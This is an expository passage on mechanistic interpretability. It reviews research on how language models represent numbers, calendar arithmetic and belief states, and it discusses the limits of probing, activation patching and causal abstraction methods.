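In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that activations for a number *a* are close to a linear function of nine quantities. One is *a* itself, and the others are

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of *T* gives a circle on which numbers that differ by *T* share the same position. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix. A number's position on the *T* = 10 circle gives its last digit, and its position on the *T* = 2 circle shows whether it is odd or even.

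On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. To add 6 and 8 on the circle with *T* = 10, we add 216° and 288° to get 504°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144°, the angle for 4, which is the last digit of 14. On the circle with *T* = 100, the angles are 21.6° and 28.8°, and their sum is 50.4°, the angle for 14. That circle would be enough if it were accurate, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so the circles with smaller *T* help to distinguish them. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm because adding angles resembles turning the hand of a clock.

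To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed *a* to another number, then replaced its activation and measured how far the output moved back towards the original answer. In GPT-J, a replacement built from the nine-part helix moved the output 86% as far as the full original activation did, compared with 73% for one built from the nine directions along which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

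They then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. Their percentages measure different things, so it is worth setting them side by side:

| Part of GPT-J | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
| 20 of 448 attention heads | 84% of the effect of restoring all the heads |
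| 11 of 28 MLP layers | 95% of the effect of restoring all the MLP layers |
| 1% of MLP neurons, with the rest fixed at their averages | Correct answers to 80% of the problems |
| The same neurons, with inputs calculated from the helix | About 75% of the accuracy with their real inputs |

The last row is the strictest test because it replaces the neurons' real inputs with the inputs the theory predicts. The last two rows together imply that the helix account reproduces roughly 60% of the answers GPT-J gets right.

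The step that combines the two numbers is missing. Adding angles requires a formula such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

which multiplies something read from one number by something read from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this multiplication in the model. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. And on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the ordinary directions of variation did better than the helix, so the models probably store numbers in some further way too.

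### August plus six

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. It doesn't move half a turn around the circle of months, even though weekdays and months each lie on a circle in language models.

Llama's mistakes are evidence that it doesn't find the answer by rotating around a circle. A rotation should work equally well whether the answer comes before or after the end of the year. But Llama got every question right when the two inputs summed to at most 12, and only 55% right when the sum was higher. Also, a probe couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the model had combined the two inputs by layer 18.

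To test causality, Feucht and colleagues found the small subspace that holds the answer in each task, then copied its contents from one task to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer "February", and copying from other sums gave the right month about as often as the model normally does. Copying from months to addition produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, a figure that includes odd cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. Even when the model got a month question wrong, the activation copied from it often contained the right sum, so the mistake must have come from converting the sum back to a month.

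The sums again lie on circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of its own work, describes each circle as solving a small addition problem in parallel. For 6 + 8, the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. The numbers 4 and 24 leave the same remainders, so the model needs the circles with longer periods to identify 14.

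Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on only 28 of the layer's MLP neurons, about 0.2% of them. Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy without these neurons, and then with only these neurons active in that MLP layer:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | Only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Weekdays, 1–7 days later | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, 1–12 months later | 81% | 37% | 78% |
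| Hours, 1–24 hours later | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The rest of the network ran normally throughout, so the last column shows how much of one layer's work these neurons explain, not how much of the whole task. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the answers.

These neurons may supply the missing multiplication. In Llama's MLP layers, each neuron computes two values from the activation and multiplies them. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons had one value that depended mostly on the starting time and another that depended mostly on the number of hours to add. In plain addition, however, both values depended on both numbers in every neuron, so this explanation fits the questions about hours better than it fits plain addition.

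Steering gave weaker support. When the researchers moved the circles to the angles for a different sum, the model usually gave the matching answer, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The weekday results are also inconsistent, since swaps with addition worked best if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0. Nobody has yet explained how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

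*Algorithms in a real LLM* trained its own probes for the six circles in Llama-3.1-8B, and each had an R² above 0.93. This confirms that probes can read the circles, but doesn't show what the neurons do with them. *The Shape of Addition* studies sums of more than two numbers, and attributes mistakes to noise that pushes a continuous representation towards the wrong digit.

### Keeping track of probabilities

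In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started with the best possible way to predict a simple process, calculated the geometry this method would produce, and looked for that geometry in a transformer trained on the process. Researchers studying line breaks and addition instead started with a trained model and worked out its procedure.

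The process has hidden states. At every step it emits a token and may move to another state, and an observer sees only the tokens. To predict well, the observer needs to keep a probability for each state, called a belief state, and update it after every token. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the observer thinks they are equally likely. The next token has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the process was in state A is now

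(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If the process also has a 10% chance of switching states after each token, the probability that it is in A for the next one is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. A single formula covers both steps:

new belief = *b*T / (sum of the entries of *b*T)

Here *b* is the list of current probabilities. T is a table for the observed token, and its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, starting in state *i*, emits this token and moves to state *j*.

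With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one such process, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs of an ideal observer, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. To rule out that a linear map could produce this shape from any activations, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and the pattern collapsed to a point. They also found that a map fitted to 20% of the data worked on the other 80%.

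The researchers used a second process to test whether the model represents more than its prediction of the next token. This process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The second bit is random regardless of the first, but an observer has to remember the first to predict the third. Distances between the transformer's activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. For this process, the researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to find the geometry.

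Finding the right probabilities doesn't show how the transformer calculates them. The formula processes the text one token at a time, whereas an attention layer combines information from many tokens at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that attention adds weighted vectors inside the triangle of beliefs. This produces a fractal noticeably different in shape from the correct one, which appears only at the end of the layer, after the MLP.

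### Belief states in ordinary text

Nobody knows the hidden process behind English, so nobody can calculate an ideal observer's beliefs about it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore generated text with a known hidden variable. Jerpelea used Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents, steering it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring, and after each token the steering had a 5% chance of moving to one of the two neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on these documents alone.

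A linear map from the new model's activations predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The map's most probable state was the true one 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. But the R² was still 0.41 on the same documents for a second model, which was trained on text where the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising each direction's effect on the text, and only the remaining 0.08 might reflect knowledge of how the states follow one another. The gap between the two models disappeared before the first switch in each document, where that knowledge doesn't help, which supports this interpretation.

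The eight states themselves also formed a ring in the first model. Activations that still reflect the previous state would draw each state's average towards its neighbours, and that alone would produce a ring, so Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch. A circle with the states in their true order explained 38% of the variation among their averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. This suggests that the order in which hidden states follow one another can shape a concept's geometry, in addition to the word statistics discussed earlier.

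Experiments on models trained on natural text have found less. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers and found curves that track a known process, and *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026) reproduces that set-up. But the process was in the prompt, and the lists do not resemble ordinary prose.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes without knowing what the hidden states might be, and found 13 promising groups of features. If a group represents probabilities, a point's position between the corners should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group does. Five groups passed this test in at least some conditions, and none of the three groups made from randomly chosen features did.

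The best candidate is a group of six features whose corners seem to stand for first-, second- and third-person text. It had the highest steering score, 0.42, although one random group scored 0.36. It passed the prediction test only near the corners of the triangle and failed in the interior, where a mixture of probabilities should matter most. Passing the test also doesn't show that the features represent probabilities, because any two features that carry different information will together predict better than either one alone. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. A stricter test would compare the position in the triangle with a prediction from all the group's features.

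## How much do these findings settle about the algorithmic level?

When a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, it is tempting to draw stronger conclusions than the probe supports. One is that the model uses this information. Another is that truth is a variable in the algorithm the model runs, as the carried digit is in column addition. Each claim needs its own evidence:

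| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the property | Accuracy on new examples that beats a baseline using the text alone |
| The model uses the property | Changing it in the activations changes the output as predicted |
| The property is a variable in the model's algorithm | The model computes it from the inputs the algorithm specifies, and changing it together with other variables gives the algorithm's answers |

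For most of the directions researchers have found, the evidence supports the middle claim at best. The accounts of line breaking and addition come closest to supporting the last claim, but both have gaps.

### A probe is not a steering vector

The quickest way to test whether a model uses a property would be to add the probe's weights to the activations, but the earlier example of four statements in a plane showed that this can change other properties too. In that example, a change of coordinates turned the difference in means but left the probe as it was. The reverse can also happen. If we start again with the probe (1, 0) and the difference in means (3, 0), replacing every point (*x*, *y*) with (*x* + *y*, *y*) turns the probe but leaves the difference in means as it was.

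The true point (3, 1) moves to (4, 1) and its false counterpart (0, 1) moves to (1, 1), so the displacement between them is still (3, 0). But a probe with weights (1, 0) would now give *x* + *y*. To recover *x*, the probe needs weights (1, −1), which subtract the second coordinate from the first. Adding (1, −1) to an activation in the new coordinates is the same as adding (2, −1) in the old ones, which changes both truth and the other property.

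In general, if a matrix A changes the coordinates, a displacement *v* and a probe *w* change by different rules:

*v* → A*v*

*w* → (A⁻¹)ᵀ*w*

The two rules agree for rotations but not for changes that stretch or skew the space. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into displacements gives consistent results under every invertible change of coordinates, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. Converting a probe into a displacement requires a way of measuring lengths and angles, such as the causal inner product, and the result depends on which one we choose.

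In Yao and colleagues' "group action" argument, the group is the set of coordinate changes that we agree to treat as redescriptions of the same representation. If it includes every invertible linear change, we can still say that some points lie on a line or that a feature takes up two dimensions, but not that two features are at right angles, because a redescription could change the angle. Claims about angles make sense only if we restrict the group to shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and claims about lengths require us to exclude the rescaling too. Yao and colleagues want researchers to state the group as part of any claim about a representation, along with the kind of object they found and how they found it.

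Sometimes the architecture limits the choice. An attention head compares two tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query vector and the other's key vector. Suppose two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we double the first entry of every key and halve the first entry of every query, all the dot products stay the same, and so does the model's output. But the keys are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are only 53° apart, so what the model computes doesn't determine the angle between them. Many models rotate their queries and keys to encode position, which rules out some of these changes but not all. Rescaling the queries and keys in this way doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't cast doubt on angles measured there.

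One could reply that training produces one specific set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but say researchers would have to show that the angles are stable across training runs before generalising from them.

The argument undermines the habit of treating different vectors as rival estimates of one "truth direction", but it doesn't undermine successful steering experiments. In a 2023 method for making models more truthful, researchers tried a probe's weights, a difference in means and a direction from contrast-consistent search as alternatives for the same intervention. The difference in means is a displacement, but the other two are probes, one trained with labels and one without. If one of them steers the model well, we learn little about the others.

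### Can patching create the effect it is looking for?

Activation patching can mislead, although it seems safer because it takes its values from a real run of the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a single direction can produce the predicted output even when the model normally doesn't use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and

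output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Running the network on 1 and on 5 gives (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first adds 2 to each of the first two entries, because they sum to 1 in the first run and 5 in the second. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the network doesn't normally use this direction to compute its output. The patch changes the output because it turns the difference in the first unit into a nonzero value in the second.

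Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use the signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute nothing. The researchers searched for the direction in this MLP, and then in the residual stream, that best carried the signal. They then patched from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, which should make the model choose the wrong name. In the table, a shift of 100% cancels the model's preference for the right name, and a larger one reverses it:

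| What they patched | Average shift | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The best direction in the MLP | 47% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 14% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 124% | 54.8% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 141% | 74.8% |

One direction in the MLP had a sizeable effect even though replacing the whole layer had almost none. The layer has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector with only 768 entries to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space can't affect the output. Directions with no effect are therefore easy to find in this layer.

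Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the method used to find these directions. They argue that normal activations also vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may well include a component along such directions.

They try to show this with the copying network, where the right direction is (0, 0, 1), the third unit. Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the right direction would fail the test. But this result comes from using the vector at its reduced length. The original test patches along the direction the vector spans, and if we rescale the vector to length 1, the output is the full 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also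 gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction affects the output in this network, so the test doesn't distinguish the two here. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions.

The reply is stronger on the experiments. Wu and colleagues think the search for a direction failed, rather than succeeded misleadingly, because the direction it found changes only 4% of the answers. Measuring shifts can exaggerate small effects, because a drop in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a shift of about 50% without changing any answer. They also criticise a second experiment, on recalling facts, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

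Makelov and colleagues measured shifts because several components often share a signal. Three components that each shift the preference by 47% could together change the answer. But if this MLP were one of them, patching all of it should have helped, unless two parts of the layer carried the signal and cancelled each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in every such layer.

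The two groups disagree more about what to call the results than about the results themselves. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and both groups accept the direction in the residual stream. It seems sensible to compare any direction with a patch of the whole component and to test it on examples not used to find it. Many of the interventions described earlier, such as those on weekdays and line breaks, acted on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely.

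### Matching a network to an algorithm

To show that a property is a variable in an algorithm, we have to start with a specific algorithm. A standard example comes from a puzzle that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Two squares and two circles get a "yes", and so do a square with a star and a circle with a moon. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables:

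*B*₁ = whether the first pair matches

*B*₂ = whether the second pair matches

answer = whether *B*₁ equals *B*₂

Suppose the input is two squares and two circles, so the answer is "yes". If we run the algorithm on another input whose second pair doesn't match, and copy only the value of *B*₂ from that run into the first, the answer changes to "no". If a network runs this algorithm, some part of its activations should play the role of *B*₂, and copying that part between runs should change the network's answer in the same way.

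Causal abstraction turns this into a general condition. Feucht and colleagues describe both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables with rules for calculating each one from others. Let τ be a function that translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the corresponding intervention

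for every intervention that the translation covers. Even an exact match doesn't show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. For that, τ must calculate each variable from its own separate part of the network.

Distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used in GPT-2, looks for these parts. For *B*₂, it works as follows:

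1. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions *B*₂ may take up.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activation space, and assign the first few rotated coordinates to *B*₂.
3. Pick two inputs, and use the algorithm to calculate the right answer after copying *B*₂ from one to the other.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations. Copy the coordinates assigned to *B*₂ between the runs, rotate back, and let the network finish.
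5. Adjust the rotation to bring the network's answer closer to the calculated one, leaving the network's own weights alone.
6. Repeat the last three steps for many pairs of inputs, then measure on new pairs how often the network and the algorithm agree.

Researchers call this final score interchange intervention accuracy. In a network trained on the puzzle, they could match the two variables to separate groups of neurons only after a rotation.

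### What if the mapping can be anything?

A rotation can isolate any variable that has its own linear subspace, including one whose values form a circle, but not a symbol stored in an onion code, where all positions share the same space. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more flexible mappings, but these quickly make the test too easy to pass.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that calculates *B*₁, then calculates the final answer directly from all four objects, without ever calculating *B*₂. A non-linear mapping can still find *B*₂ by combining the stored values of *B*₁ and the answer, because *B*₂ equals *B*₁ when the answer is "yes" and differs from it when the answer is "no". The same kind of combination let non-linear probes read black and white from an Othello model that stored "mine" and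 "theirs".

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the mapping may be any invertible function, every algorithm for the task matches the network. They assume that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's variables, that different inputs give different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

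Roughly, this works because a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variables and put them in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the remaining layers give the right answer. The mapping is then performing the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't solve the task, but their experiments included some. They used the names task again, with Pythia language models and an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. A non-linear mapping achieved perfect accuracy even for models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible mapping was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The two smallest models never learned it, but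 a mapping could still match the algorithm to them, less accurately after training than before. A good match under such a mapping therefore doesn't even show that the network can do the task.

With rotations, accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear representations, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even rotations may learn part of the task.

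If researchers allow any mapping, almost every algorithm passes, so *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) restricts itself to linear mappings. But with this restriction, researchers assume in advance that the variables are linear, which is part of what they want to find out.

### When does a match explain anything?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and would even say that a network "implements" any algorithm that matches it under any mapping, because the mapping lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they say that not every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested cases. For example, if a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided she can tell them apart.

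In one study, variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would handle unusual versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two others might get the same question with prices in Turkish lira.

This standard counts against at least some of the non-linear matches. Sutter and colleagues' mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on. But it worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new cases are.

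A powerful mapping could also learn the puzzle's rule itself and then give the right answer for any new input, even in a random network. We can exclude such cases by requiring the algorithm to predict what the network does without any intervention, including its mistakes. A random network would fail this test because it mostly gives wrong answers, while the algorithm predicts right ones. The mistakes that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama's calendar arithmetic, concentrated in sums above 12, are the kind of evidence this test requires.

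Geiger and colleagues also remark that nobody knows of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model, and a version of their paper that cites work from 2026 still includes this remark. Whether it holds depends partly on what "non-linear" means. The curves for weekdays, numbers and character counts don't contradict the remark, because each fits in a flat subspace that a rotation can find. The onion code is non-linear, but researchers found it in small recurrent networks, not in a language model. The mean and standard deviation in Llama-3.2-1B come closer to a counterexample, but they may form a single two-dimensional variable.

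None of these cases refutes the remark, although a counterexample could exist elsewhere. The lack of one here is only weak evidence that non-linear variables are rare, because most searches use linear methods, which would miss them. A search with very flexible mappings would find apparent examples whether or not they were real.

### Data structures, procedures and rival descriptions

Researchers disagree about where findings like these belong among Marr's three levels. His middle, algorithmic level covers both representations and algorithms, so one could say that finding a representation is already a finding at that level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) also places representations there, but within the level it separates semantic interpretation, which identifies the properties a model represents and uses, from algorithmic interpretation, which identifies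 the operations the model performs on them. On this view, finding a direction can identify a representation without showing what the model does with it.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place activation patching, sparse autoencoders and the study of representational geometry at the implementation level, one below the algorithmic level, alongside recordings from single brain cells. They would study a model's algorithm through its behavior, such as its error patterns. This classification seems to fit the tools better than the results, because Gurnee and colleagues used such tools to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku compares a character count with a line width, which is a step in an algorithm.

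Another view is that a network may not have a single correct algorithmic description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms. This is harmless when one description is just a less detailed version of another. For example, an algorithm that calculates *B*₁ and then does everything else in one step can be true of the same network as one that also calculates *B*₂. It matters when two descriptions differ on untested cases.

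We may learn little about a procedure from finding a representation it uses. Marks and Tegmark used labels to find a truth direction in Llama-2, and steering along it changes whether the model calls a statement true. But to judge "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", the model might recall Denver's country and compare it with Vietnam, or it might only measure how strongly it associates the two names. The direction would be useful in either case, so it is at most a very incomplete finding about the algorithmic level. It is also uncertain whether the direction represents truth, since a direction for likely text had nearly as strong an effect in the same test.

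Brinkmann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, trained without plural labels, to find directions that represent plurals. Changing these directions changes the grammar of a model's translations, so the model uses them. It could use them to match a verb to its subject or, more crudely, to the nearest noun. After "the keys to the cabinet", the first procedure gives a plural verb and the second a singular one. Changing the plural direction at "keys" and then at "cabinet" would show which noun the model relies on. The autoencoder can't show this by itself, because it identifies features but not the steps that connect them.

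Dai and colleagues found not only a grid of entities and relations but also part of the procedure that uses it, because shifting the indices at each step of the retrieval changed the scores of the answers as predicted. At least two descriptions of that procedure still fit, since the model may look up a relation by its place in the story or by its meaning. The experiments on longer lists complicate the description further, because models in them combined several ways of finding an answer.

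Representations can still help narrow down the possible procedures. Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each network, all at least 96% accurate. They then scored pairs of algorithms from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that their networks' representations were harder to tell apart. Pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01.

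They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the names task, which earlier studies suggest the two families solve with different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence that the score detects algorithms, because models in the same family also share their training text and much of their design. A better test would compare models that have the same design and training text but learned different procedures.
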